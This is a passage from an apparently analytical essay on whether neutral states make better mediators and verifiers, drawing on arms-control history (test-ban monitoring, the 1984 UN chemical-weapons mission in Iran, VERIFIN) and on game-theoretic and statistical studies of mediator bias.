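The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, a scheme close to the third trial's. The group worked out technical specifications for the stations and tested them, and met in late 1995 to recommend the auxiliary network. The software from Arlington moved to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in stages, ending in early 2002. Other networks monitor sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Finland's main array was among the first primary stations certified, according to the University of Helsinki's *Nuclear test monitoring*.

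The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no counterpart to the scientific commission that the eight nonaligned states proposed in 1962. The Vienna secretariat supplies data, and governments decide for themselves whether a country has cheated. Ringdal and colleagues point out that each government therefore needs its own experts. This favours countries like Sweden and Norway that have trained seismologists for decades, and leaves others dependent on foreign analysis. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty has not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so governments cannot yet use its on-site inspections.

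Sweden's contribution is clearest in the long period when there was little to negotiate. The end of the Cold War did not depend on a Swedish chairman, and full negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994. They took less than three years, and would probably have taken longer if the delegates had first had to design and test a seismic network. Norway also had the skills to lead the work, but Moscow could more easily have refused a proposal from a NATO member whose largest seismic array the Pentagon had paid for.

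### The Six Nation Initiative

Sweden also took part in a more ambitious offer, which failed. In October 1985 it joined Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico and Tanzania in asking Reagan and Gorbachev to stop testing for twelve months. The six leaders said that if verification was the obstacle, they were ready to help arrange for third parties to do it, according to a Soviet news agency report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). In August 1986, at Ixtapa in Mexico, they offered to help monitor the American and Soviet test sites. Not all six were nonaligned, since Greece belonged to NATO.

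Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so a monitored halt suited him. Time reported, however, that Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could work out verification, and that the military and the main weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing, partly for his missile defence programme. Neutral monitors could answer the complaint that a ban was hard to verify, but they could not make a government stop testing if it wanted to continue.

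The Reagan administration was more interested in a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, which the Senate had not approved. In a statement of 14 March 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), the president gave "the highest priority" in nuclear testing to verifying that limit and a related treaty on peaceful explosions. He proposed a method called CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast its shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Reagan also invited Soviet scientists to Nevada that April to examine the equipment and monitor an American test. Because CORRTEX could only measure explosions, it could not verify a halt to testing, and it had no role for a third country. In 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 1974 treaty took effect two years later.

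In January 1987 a British minister told Parliament that the government, which tested its own weapons in Nevada, welcomed the six's emphasis on verification but thought it "premature" to act (Hansard, 1987). By then a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so Moscow had let in scientists from its rival before any from the six.

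### Whose aircraft?

A similar argument arose at the European disarmament conference in Stockholm in 1986. The Soviet Union had just agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, wanted to limit them to two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, and keep them away from restricted military areas. NATO governments feared that a host could thwart an inspection by supplying defective aircraft, so they suggested using neutral planes. Western diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) said the dispute could prevent an agreement.

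On paper, neutral aircraft would have addressed both sides' worries. The host would not have had to let a rival's plane, possibly carrying hidden sensors, fly over its bases, and the inspectors would not have had to rely on the host's pilots. But the conference did not adopt the idea. The final text left the choice of aircraft to agreement between the inspecting and inspected states, so a host could hold out for its own plane. In return, the inspectors could choose the route, speed and altitude within the area they had asked to see, and one of them could watch the navigation instruments. These rules made cheating harder without involving a third country.

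The inspections were a larger change than the planes. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had accepted for the first time that foreigners had an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory. The neutrals had to accept inspectors too. A chairman's statement attached to the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) reaffirms that states have a right to join alliances or to be neutral, and adds that they will not use that right to get around the inspection system.

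### A chemical bomb in Iran

Iran told the United Nations in November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. The following March the Secretary-General sent four specialists to investigate. Gustav Andersson was a chemist at the Swedish defence institute in Umeå, and Ulrich Imobersteg ran the Swiss defence ministry's division for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The other two, a Spanish army doctor and an Australian defence scientist, came from countries allied with the United States.

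On 14 March the team examined an unexploded bomb in open desert at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, with liquid leaking around its damaged fuse. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes what followed almost hour by hour. Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed the fuse and drew off 40 to 50 millilitres of the liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples and took them to Tehran themselves. The next morning, detector paper turned red, which indicated mustard gas, and tests for two other kinds of agent were negative.

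The team then put one millilitre into each of three bottles, packed each bottle in a jar of charcoal and wrapped the jars in plastic. A courier took one bottle to Umeå. The other two went to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, which kept one in reserve. The Swedish chemists found no sign of tampering on the package. Both laboratories separated the liquid into its components and identified them with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. They also used magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. Umeå reported more than 98 per cent mustard gas, and Spiez just under 90 per cent with a suspected 5 per cent of a related compound.

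The second sample had a weaker chain of custody. On 18 March, as the team was about to leave, Iranian officials showed it liquid that a Guard had reportedly collected from another leaking bomb the day before. The specialists asked for pieces of the bomb, but the officials said there was no time to fetch them. Umeå found that the liquid was more than 75 per cent tabun, a nerve agent, and Spiez found about 50 per cent. The Swiss chemists thought much of the rest had formed when the tabun reacted with water, so the sample may have decayed at different rates in the two bottles. The difference did not affect the identification.

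Two laboratories can agree on what a liquid is without being able to establish where it came from, so the team relied on the patients for evidence about the tabun. The Spanish doctor examined six of the more than forty men in a field hospital after the reported attack and found the pinpoint pupils, tremors and vomiting that nerve agents cause. Two of them were reported to have far too little of the enzyme that these agents block. Iran would have found it hard to stage all this in a day, though the specialists never saw the second bomb.

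All four specialists concluded that mustard gas and tabun had been used in aerial bombs in the areas they inspected. They could not determine how widely, and they did not name Iraq. They printed the Spanish instructions they had found on the fuses, although one of them was Spanish. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considered one attack conclusively verified and thought the evidence made at least six other allegations more credible. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons, but Iraq continued to use them. A second mission, in early 1986, did name Iraqi forces. *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* reports that the mission also warned that they were using the weapons on "a more intense scale" than before.

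### Finland's Blue Books and the designated laboratories

The Umeå and Spiez laboratories both belonged to defence establishments. Finland took a different approach in 1973, when the chemist Jorma K. Miettinen began a project on detecting chemical weapons. According to the University of Helsinki, the project was valuable because it was open, whereas until then only the military had done such research. The Finns published their methods and reference data in 22 "Blue Books" between 1977 and 1994 and distributed them at the Geneva talks on a chemical weapons ban, according to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*. Delegations could therefore check the methods years before anyone had to accept an unwelcome result based on them.

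The Finns also tested whether different laboratories could reach the same answer. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992) accompanied a report on one such comparison, in which laboratories applied the procedures to simulated samples from a military site. The project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994. Its independence is limited, since Finland's foreign ministry provides most of its money and a senior ministry official has chaired its board.

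The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, made this kind of comparison a rule. At least two laboratories must examine any sample that inspectors send away for analysis. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the system, chooses them from a list of designated laboratories that have passed regular tests. The list has included laboratories in the United States, Russia and China as well as in Switzerland, Sweden and Finland. The Finnish procedures were meant to be the basis for accrediting these laboratories, according to the OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*. When UN investigators brought samples back from Syria in 2013, four designated laboratories analysed them. In *VERIFIN at forty*, a speech he gave as Finland's foreign minister, Tuomioja (2013) attributes VERIFIN's selection to its expertise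 and does not mention neutrality.

### What made a result credible

Tuomioja had an obvious reason to praise a Finnish laboratory, but the rest of the record mostly supports him. Nationality helped people get appointed. A UN team of four Americans would have had trouble in Tehran in 1984, and a Swedish chairman was easier for Moscow to accept than an American one. Once the sample or the waveform was in the laboratory, the method mattered more than nationality. Around the time of the UN mission, the Belgian toxicologist Aubin Heyndrickx said he had evidence that fungal toxins had also been used against Iranian soldiers. Other leading toxicologists, including Americans, agreed that his procedures could not conclusively detect them. Washington had been accusing the Soviet Union of using such toxins in Asia, so the American experts were rejecting a claim that might have helped their own government.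 The laboratories at Umeå and Spiez tested the bomb liquid for fungal toxins and found none.

Outsiders find it hard to judge a tester's skill, so publication and duplicate analysis are very useful. When a method is published, rivals can object to it before they know whom the result will hurt. A second laboratory can expose an error or a lie by the first, provided the two do not share the same mistake. The 1984 investigation was weaker on this point than it looks, because Andersson sent samples to his own institute and Imobersteg sent them to a laboratory of his own ministry. Their results were credible mainly because two separate laboratories identified the same agents and offered their spectra to anyone who asked. In Korea in the 1950s, the supervisory commission's official neutrality was no substitute for such checks.

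A government can still reject a neutral laboratory's result. In April 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister said that Spiez had found traces of a different agent, BZ, in the samples. Russia cited Spiez because the laboratory was respected, but continued to reject the findings. The OPCW replied within days that the traces came from a control sample it had added to check the laboratories' work. It could explain them quickly because it had prepared the sample itself.

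## What formal models say about impartial and partial mediators

Each side in a dispute needs to know how much the other would concede before choosing to fight, but it cannot measure this or rely on what the other says. A state that would back down has as much reason to threaten war as one that would fight. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because a state loses nothing by making them. Several have built models of when a third party's statements are more credible than the rivals' own. Their results often contradict the common view that a mediator should have no stake in the dispute.

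### A warning from someone who only wants peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who cares only about preventing war will struggle to persuade anyone. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and A can offer B either 0.3 or 0.6. A weak B accepts either offer, while a strong B fights unless it gets 0.6. A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong. War would be worth 0.3 to A after costs.

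If A offers 0.6, B accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak and gets 0.3 from a war when B is strong, for an average of (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. This gamble is A's best choice given what it knows, not a misjudgment.

Now suppose a mediator has its own information about B, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and reports it truthfully. It reports "strong" in 34 cases out of 100, and B is strong in 27 of those, so A then puts the chance of a strong B at about 79 per cent. The low offer would now bring A only about 0.38, so A offers 0.6 and keeps 0.4. After a report of "weak", the chance that B is strong is under 5 per cent, and A makes the low offer. War happens only when B is strong and the mediator reports "weak", which is 3 per cent of the time.

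A gains very little from this advice, as its average payoff rises only from 0.58 to 0.586. Most of the benefit goes to a strong B and to anyone else a war would hurt. The mediator's information must also be right at least 87.5 per cent of the time, or A would do better to ignore the warning and gamble.

A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to lie when it learns that B is probably weak. If it tells A the truth, A makes the low offer, and there is an almost 5 per cent chance that B is strong and fights. If it reports "strong", A makes the high offer and there is no war. So it reports "strong" whatever it learns. A can work this out and ignores the report, and the risk of war goes back up to 30 per cent.

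A mediator that shared A's interests would report truthfully. It would not want A to give up an extra 0.3 of the prize unnecessarily, so it would tell A to stand firm when B was probably weak. A can therefore believe the mediator when it advises a concession.

### How partial the mediator has to be

In Kydd's own model, A can choose from a range of offers and B's cost of fighting can take many values. The mediator always dislikes war but may also care how the rivals divide the prize. Kydd finds that the mediator can be honest with A only if its bias towards A falls between two limits. A mediator with too little bias exaggerates B's resolve, while one with too much encourages A to take risks that A would rather avoid, like an ally who wants a victory without having to bear the war's burdens. In the worked example, an ally who put the value of a war to A at 0.33 instead of 0.30 would already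 have reason to tell A that a strong B is weak.

The lower limit on the mediator's bias is small when its information is good. Suppose the mediator counts A's payoff as its own and also regards any war as an additional loss. If its information is 90 per cent accurate, it will still report truthfully as long as the additional loss is less than about six times the value of the whole prize. At 99 per cent accuracy, the figure is about 69 times. In the formulas in Kydd's appendix, the required bias likewise falls towards zero as the mediator's errors disappear. A mediator who wants only peace is tempted to exaggerate because it may be wrong in judging B weak. If it were never wrong, A's low offer to a weak B would be safe and the mediator would have no reason to lie. The model therefore supports using a mildly sympathetic mediator with excellent information much more strongly than it supports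 using an outright ally.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two warnings. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied that "the British won't fight". The warning was true, but Haig later acknowledged that his sympathies were with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, while NATO was bombing the country over Kosovo. The Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest terms.

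The cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it. The bombing gave Milošević other reasons to settle, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the invasion threat was unimportant. Galtieri might have dismissed the same warning even from a friend.

Good mediators of this kind are also hard to find, because people usually learn about a government by spending time with it, and they may come to share its views. Haig could judge British intentions partly because he had worked with British officials for years, which also made Argentina less likely to trust him. Some European neutrals were better placed. Finnish diplomats came from a Western democracy and knew Moscow unusually well, so they came close to what Kydd's model requires when they told Western delegates in Geneva how far the Russians would go. By the same logic, the Soviets had less reason to believe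 a Finn's warning about Western resolve.

### Vouching for both sides

A mediator's bias is much more damaging when the problem is mistrust. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) models two states that each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. Each gets 1 if both keep it and 0 if both cheat. A state that keeps it while the other cheats suffers a loss. Some states would rather keep the agreement than cheat a partner that keeps it, but neither state knows whether the other is one of them.

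Suppose a trustworthy state would lose 2 if cheated and gain only 0.5 by cheating while the other state cooperated. It will still refuse to cooperate unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other state will cooperate. Two trustworthy states can therefore fail to reach an agreement. A mediator who has seen how each behaved in earlier dealings could reassure them both.

A mediator that favours A cannot credibly vouch for A to B. It would be happy to see A cheat B, so it would vouch for A whatever it knew, and B ignores it. A could still trust its advice about B, but the agreement needs both states. A mediator that wants only cooperation is not credible either, because it vouches for everyone. In a single round of the game, both states can believe a mediator only if it would rather have no deal than see either one cheat the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse".

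A mediator might have such preferences because it wants a compromise for its own sake, and cheating makes an outright victory for one side more likely. It must also not fear war too much, or it will again say whatever gets the agreement signed. That condition is hard for a small neutral state near a possible battlefield to meet.

Reputation can make up for a moderate amount of bias. In a repeated version of the game, the parties keep using a mediator until it vouches for a state that then cheats, so a mediator who wants to be asked again has reason to be careful about vouching. Kydd suggests that Scandinavian countries, which specialise in conflict resolution, could give their diplomats this incentive. President Clinton had much less reason to think about future mediation when he brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders together at Camp David in 2000, because success would have been enormously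 valuable and he might never get a similar chance.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for relying on states with a long record of neutrality. But it assumes that the parties find out when someone has cheated. If a violation can stay hidden for years, as with a secret weapons programme, the mediator risks much less by vouching for a state that cheats.

Some of the disagreement about bias comes from different definitions. In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator is indifferent between all possible settlements. In Rauchhaus's similar 2006 model, a neutral mediator prefers a settlement between the two on offer. Rauchhaus finds that such a mediator can be credible about resolve. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, note that this result depends on the rivals' prior beliefs and on the mediator having its own source of information. In both models,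 a mediator who only wants to avoid war is ineffective. A state that openly wants a particular compromise may therefore be more useful than one with no opinion about the outcome.

### Where the mediator gets its information

Kydd and Rauchhaus both assume that the mediator knows something the rivals don't. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if the mediator can learn about the rivals only by talking to them.

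In the worked example, the mediator would have to ask B whether it was strong. If A trusts the mediator, a weak B will get 0.3 by admitting weakness and 0.6 by claiming strength, so it claims strength. If A doesn't trust the mediator, B loses nothing by being honest, but its honesty has no effect. In this kind of bargaining, therefore, no mediator can both get this information and use it.

Fey and Ramsay prove a more general version, in which the mediator may favour either side or neither and may hold any number of public or private meetings. Any outcome the mediator can produce is one the rivals could also have reached by talking directly.

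The proof shows how the rivals could do the mediator's work themselves. A mediator might combine what each side says with chance before recommending a settlement. To copy this, each rival announces its cost of war and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. As long as one of them chose at random, every result is equally likely, so the other cannot rig it. They use the result to pick the recommendation the mediator would have made. If either departs from that recommendation, both reject the settlement and go to war, so neither has a reason to depart.

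The theorem has four main assumptions. Each side is uncertain only about the other's cost of fighting or similar private matters, such as resolve. Either side can refuse a settlement and fight. The mediator has no information of its own, and it cannot reward, punish or force anyone. The theorem compares mediation with direct talks in which the rivals can communicate freely. In 1980 the United States and Iran were not talking freely, which was enough to make a messenger useful. The theorem also compares only the outcomes that are possible. Rivals who could find a good settlement by themselves may still fail to do so, and a mediator may help them settle on it.

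A mediator can add more when the rivals are uncertain about facts that an outsider can investigate, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory. Fey and Ramsay's main example is Robert Gates, an American official who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He shared findings from American intelligence and war games suggesting that neither country would benefit from war. That example favours great powers over neutrals, because few small states have satellites or intelligence that the rivals lack. But the theorem doesn't rule out monitoring, where an institution observes what a country does instead of asking what it wants.

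### Keeping each side's secrets

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach a more encouraging result for impartial mediators. The mediator in their model has no information of its own, no favourite and no power to enforce anything. The main difference from Fey and Ramsay's model is that the rivals are uncertain about each other's strength, and so about who would win. A state that discovers its opponent is weak has more reason to fight, whereas learning the opponent's cost of war, as in Fey and Ramsay's model, doesn't change what a state would gain by fighting. Secrecy is therefore more valuable when the uncertainty is about strength.

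Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1. Two equally matched states would get 0.40 each from a war. In a war between a strong state and a weak one, the strong state would get 0.64 and the weak one 0.16. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.52 from fighting, so it refuses an equal split of 0.50 each.

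The mediator meets each state separately, asks whether it is strong or weak, and then either proposes a settlement or quits. The formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the mediator's best policy. If both states say they are weak, it proposes an equal split. If only one says it is strong, the mediator proposes a 0.64 share for that state about 69 per cent of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both say they are strong, it proposes an equal split about 43 per cent of the time and otherwise quits, in which case the states fight.

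A strong state that receives a proposal for an equal split cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given how often the mediator makes that proposal in each case, fighting is worth exactly 0.50 on average, so the state loses nothing by accepting. A weak state gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because the mediator might then quit and leave it to fight a strong opponent. The overall risk of war is one in seven, and even an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions could not reduce it further.

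Direct talks do worse in this example, with a risk of war of about 21 per cent. If both states declare their strength to each other in a single exchange, a strong state knows when its opponent is weak and insists on 0.64. This gives a weak state more reason to bluff, so talks between two self-declared strong states have to fail more often to deter bluffing.

The result depends on the mediator's willingness to quit. When both states are strong, the mediator must quit more than half the time, even though it knows they would accept an equal split. Kydd objected to earlier models of this kind in 2003, because a mediator who wanted to prevent conflict would not deliberately let one happen. Hörner and colleagues reply that real mediators and disputants recognise the value of a commitment to quit. But they accept that without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks, and their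 comparison covers only simple forms of direct talks.

Kydd's objection seems particularly strong for neutral states that want the prestige of a successful conference. A foreign minister who has spent years bringing two rivals to the capital is unlikely to send them home when a deal is available. An international body with fixed rules might find it easier to do so, provided its members could not change the rules during the talks.

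### What each job requires

To carry messages, a mediator mainly needs access to both rivals. If the rivals already talk freely, a go-between who only repeats their claims about resolve adds little. In 1953 Dulles hoped that Nehru would pass on his threat to escalate the Korean War. Even if the message had arrived, Beijing would have had good reason to discount it, because Dulles would have wanted to send it whether or not he meant it. Nehru could have made the threat more convincing by adding his own judgement of American intentions, but only if he had good information about Washington and, in Kydd's model, some sympathy for Beijing.

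These models have little bearing on hosting, since they begin after the rivals have accepted a mediator. A host does not have to persuade either side that the other is strong or honest, so it has no obvious need to be impartial in order to be believed. The model by Hörner and colleagues does suggest that a host that can keep separate meetings confidential is more useful than one that only supplies a conference hall.

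In theory, the case for an impartial mediator is strongest in drafting, at least when the drafter relies on what each side says in private. Both sides must trust the drafter not to leak their secrets or favor the other side in the text. Soviet delegates at the European security conference privately told neutral drafters what they could accept. This only partly matches the model, because the dispute was about wording rather than military strength, and the neutrals did not threaten to walk out to stop anyone from bluffing.

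A mediator that checks the parties' claims mainly needs its own information, from instruments, samples or inspections. Impartiality becomes important when it has to vouch for each side to the other, because it must be willing to report cheating even if that wrecks the agreement. A state that badly wants a treaty may be unwilling to do that. In 1962 all eight nonaligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee wanted nuclear testing to stop, which gave Western governments some reason to doubt their assurance that monitoring could work. More accurate instruments and duplicate analysis both make the mediator's motives less important.

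Leverage, the power to reward or penalize the parties, is useful when better information would not be enough. Algeria had some in the Tehran hostage crisis because its central bank controlled when Iran got its money, while the Colombo powers had none in 1962. These models leave out leverage, so they probably understate what a powerful and openly partial mediator can do.

Joining a bloc should therefore do the most damage to a state's work as a confidential drafter, or as a tester who vouches for both sides. It could make the state's warnings more convincing to its new allies, but only while the state kept good contacts on the other side, which governments often lose when they join a bloc.

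## What statistical studies find about impartial mediators

Svensson concludes in *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) that in civil wars since 1989, mediators with a history of supporting one side have tended to be more effective than neutral ones. This fits Kydd's argument that a biased mediator can be more credible. Other researchers dispute Svensson's conclusion, partly because they define bias differently and partly because mediators are not assigned to conflicts at random.

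### Friends of the government

Some older definitions of mediation required the mediator to be impartial, which made it impossible to test whether impartiality helped. In *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, Svensson (2007) did not require impartiality, and studied whether the two sides in internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003 reached a negotiated settlement. He counted outside mediators as biased if they had previously supported the government or the rebels. Mediators biased towards the government made a settlement more likely, while those biased towards the rebels had no such effect.

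Svensson explains this by what each side risks in a deal. A government already has recognition and usually the stronger army, and a settlement gives the rebels some recognition and military power too. The government may fear that the rebels will use their new position to demand more or resume fighting, and the rebels cannot easily make a believable promise not to. By accepting a mediator close to the government, the rebels let someone with an interest in protecting it oversee the terms.

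The same pattern could have another cause. Rebels who agree to negotiate through a mediator friendly to the government may already be losing, or may want peace more than most rebels do. The mediator would then get credit for a settlement that was likely anyway.

Svensson's second study, *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), compares the contents of peace agreements reached since 1989. He argues that neutral mediators mostly want the war to end, so they have reason to hurry the parties towards a deal even if that makes the deal worse. Biased mediators also want to protect their own side. Agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to provide for power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and third-party security guarantees. Earlier research had linked such provisions to lasting peace.

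Mediators close to the rebels were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with political power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Those close to the government were more likely to secure territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government side. Svensson acknowledges that amnesties can make peace easier to accept while letting human rights abusers go free, so a "better" agreement in this sense may not be more just.

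These results may reflect mediators' power as much as their bias. A state that has armed or financed one side in a civil war is often a large power or a neighbour, and it can offer troops or money, or threaten to withdraw support. A small neutral state usually cannot guarantee anyone's security, however well it drafts an agreement. To separate the effects of power and bias, researchers would need to compare neutral and partial mediators of similar strength, but there aren't many strong neutral states.

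### What counts as bias

Researchers have measured bias by alliances, trade, past support and similarity of political preferences. The same country can be neutral on one measure and partial on another. Cold War Finland, for example, would count as partial to Moscow based on its defence treaty but partial to the West based on its political system.

Savun (2008) studied mediation in disputes between states and separated absolute bias, a mediator's closeness to one side taken alone, from relative bias, which is how much closer it is to one side than to the other. Savun found that mediators did better if they were biased and if they had more information about the rivals, and considered relative bias the more important kind. The distinction matters for hedgers because a country that trades heavily with both rivals has a strong absolute tie to each, but its relative bias may be close to zero. If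 it then signs a large supply contract with one of them, its relative bias changes even though its relationship with the other stays the same.

The formal models define bias as a preference about the outcome, which none of these measures captures directly. A state may trade with a government whose war aims it dislikes, or sympathise with rebels it has never helped. Past support probably indicates a preference better than trade does, but it also brings contacts and leverage, either of which could explain a mediator's success.

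Two studies suggest that it may be a mistake to study impartiality in isolation. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, measured a state's impartiality separately from its interest in the dispute and found that neither predicted success alone, but their sum did. A somewhat partial state with a strong interest might therefore do at least as well as a strictly impartial state with little at stake. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that experienced envoys who know the country, the combatants and local civil society are more effective, because combatants have reasons to mislead them. The foreign ministries of both neutral and allied states can train such envoys.

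The parties' perceptions of the mediator also matter. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers build their capacity to take part in peace talks in Sri Lanka, which Svensson considers necessary for a real negotiation between such unequal sides. Treating both sides identically would have put the weaker one at a disadvantage, but after helping the Tigers, Norway came to look partial to them. A dataset that codes Norway as neutral because it had never backed the Tigers would not capture this perception.

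### How hard cases distort the comparison

Mediated international disputes are less likely to end in a peace treaty than disputes the rivals negotiate alone, and mediated agreements break down more often. This is largely because mediators mostly handle disputes that the rivals could not easily settle themselves.

The same problem can distort comparisons between neutral and partial mediators. In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, half are easy and half are hard. Without a mediator, 60 per cent of the easy disputes and 10 per cent of the hard ones would settle. A neutral mediator raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in either case, and a partial one raises it by five, so a neutral mediator is the better choice for every dispute.

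Now suppose neutrals take on 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones, while partial mediators take on the other 80 easy and 20 hard. The neutrals settle 14 easy disputes and 16 hard ones, or 30 per cent of their cases. The partial mediators settle 52 easy disputes and 3 hard ones, or 55 per cent. The neutrals' rate is lower than the 35 per cent of all 200 disputes that would have settled without a mediator.

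If researchers knew which disputes were hard, they could compare mediators separately in easy and hard disputes, and would find neutrals five points ahead in both. But they have to infer difficulty from signs such as the death toll or the length of a war. Suppose this puts one dispute in five in the wrong group. Among the disputes recorded as easy, neutrals settle 45 per cent and partial mediators 62 per cent. Among those recorded as hard, neutrals settle 23 per cent and partial mediators 40 per cent. Partial mediators, who are really five points worse, still appear 17 points better after a fairly good correction.

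Another approach is to look for a factor that affects who mediates but has no other effect on whether the dispute settles. Such a factor is hard to find in war. Neighbouring countries may be more likely to mediate, for example, but they may also be sheltering refugees or arming one side.

The example shows only what selection could do. Mediators as a group receive hard cases, but neutrals don't necessarily receive the hardest ones. Data on civil wars since 1946 suggest that democracies choose easier conflicts than other governments do, apparently because voters punish leaders for failed interventions. The European neutrals were democracies, so their record may look better than it should. Svensson found that insiders, such as religious leaders from the country at war, made a settlement more likely but also tended to take on the easiest conflicts.

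### Who offers to mediate

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. The argument depends on biased third parties being relatively ineffective. A state with ties to one side has a reason to get involved, while an impartial state that might do better often has little reason to spend money and risk its prestige on someone else's war.

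If Beber is right, too few impartial states volunteer to mediate, so the record of actual mediators understates what impartial states could achieve. Researchers could correct for the difficulty of each dispute and still miss this, because their data would contain few of the best potential mediators. But Svensson's results contradict Beber's premise that biased mediators do worse, and Beber supports that premise with qualitative evidence. Beber's argument is a good reason to be cautious about Svensson's comparison, but it cannot settle which of them is right.

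Neutral states may also be valuable because they are more willing to mediate. Switzerland and Sweden treated mediation as part of their foreign policy and gained prestige from it, so they had a motive to offer help even when they had no stake in the dispute. States that are merely uninvolved lack this motive, so if neutral states join blocs, plenty of uninvolved states will remain, but fewer of them may be willing to mediate.

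In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (2011), Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues look for sources of mediator credibility other than bias. They argue that a democratic government has more to lose by deceiving the parties, because its own press is more likely to expose it. They also expect mediators to have more accurate information as more countries become democratic. A state that joins an alliance keeps the credibility it gains from a free press, provided it remains a democracy. Finland's newspapers, for example, did not become less free when it joined NATO. The argument is weaker for secret diplomacy, since journalists cannot expose a false message they never hear about.

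### Mediators from both sides

A pair of partial mediators may be able to replace a neutral one. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved several third parties. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2023) examined how these mediators' biases combined, and called a team balanced if it included a mediator biased towards each side. Each side then has a friendly mediator who can reassure it about the terms and whose presence reveals information to the opponent.

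Menninga found that balanced teams made an agreement more likely, but only when the team was small. Larger groups can send conflicting messages, leave the work to each other or let the parties seek out the mediator they prefer. Earlier research had also found that adding mediators generally reduced the chance of success. In Burundi, uncoordinated mediators sent the parties different signals and undermined the peace process. In Angola, by contrast, the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker the Lusaka Protocol. Menninga also checked whether agreements stopped the violence, at least in the short term, but balance did not affect this in the way she had expected.

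This may be the most important statistical result for judging what is lost when neutral states join blocs, because it suggests that two aligned states, one from each bloc, might be able to do together what a neutral did alone. The supervisory commission in Korea, which was evenly divided between the two sides' nominees, is a reason not to assume the same holds for inspection. A balanced team can help rivals write an agreement because each member wants its own side to accept the result, but the same loyalties can cause deadlock when the team must decide whether one side has cheated.

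Svensson counted a mediation as biased if any mediator was biased, so his biased group includes efforts in which neutral and biased mediators worked together. He thinks such coalitions may be particularly effective. Some of the success he attributes to bias could therefore come from the neutral mediator, or from the combination.

Svensson gives an example of a neutral state bringing in a partial mediator. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the United States, Israel's main supporter, instead of between the Palestinians and Israel. This helped turn the United States from a supporter of one side into a peace broker. Norway later mediated directly between Israel and the PLO through the Oslo channel, and those talks led to the creation of the Palestinian Authority. Svensson reports that many now see Sweden's work as the more lasting achievement.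 That judgment depends on the value one places on American mediation, but Sweden's contribution would be easy to miss in a dataset that recorded only who was present at the signing.

### From civil wars to nuclear powers

The strongest findings about partial mediators come from conflicts very unlike a negotiation between Washington and either Moscow or Beijing. Svensson's and Beber's datasets begin after the Cold War, and Menninga's cases are civil wars from 1989 onwards. The United States and China do not need recognition from each other the way rebels need it from a government, and neither would have to disarm while the other kept its army. The problem that makes a pro-government mediator useful in Svensson's account is therefore mostly absent from negotiations between them.

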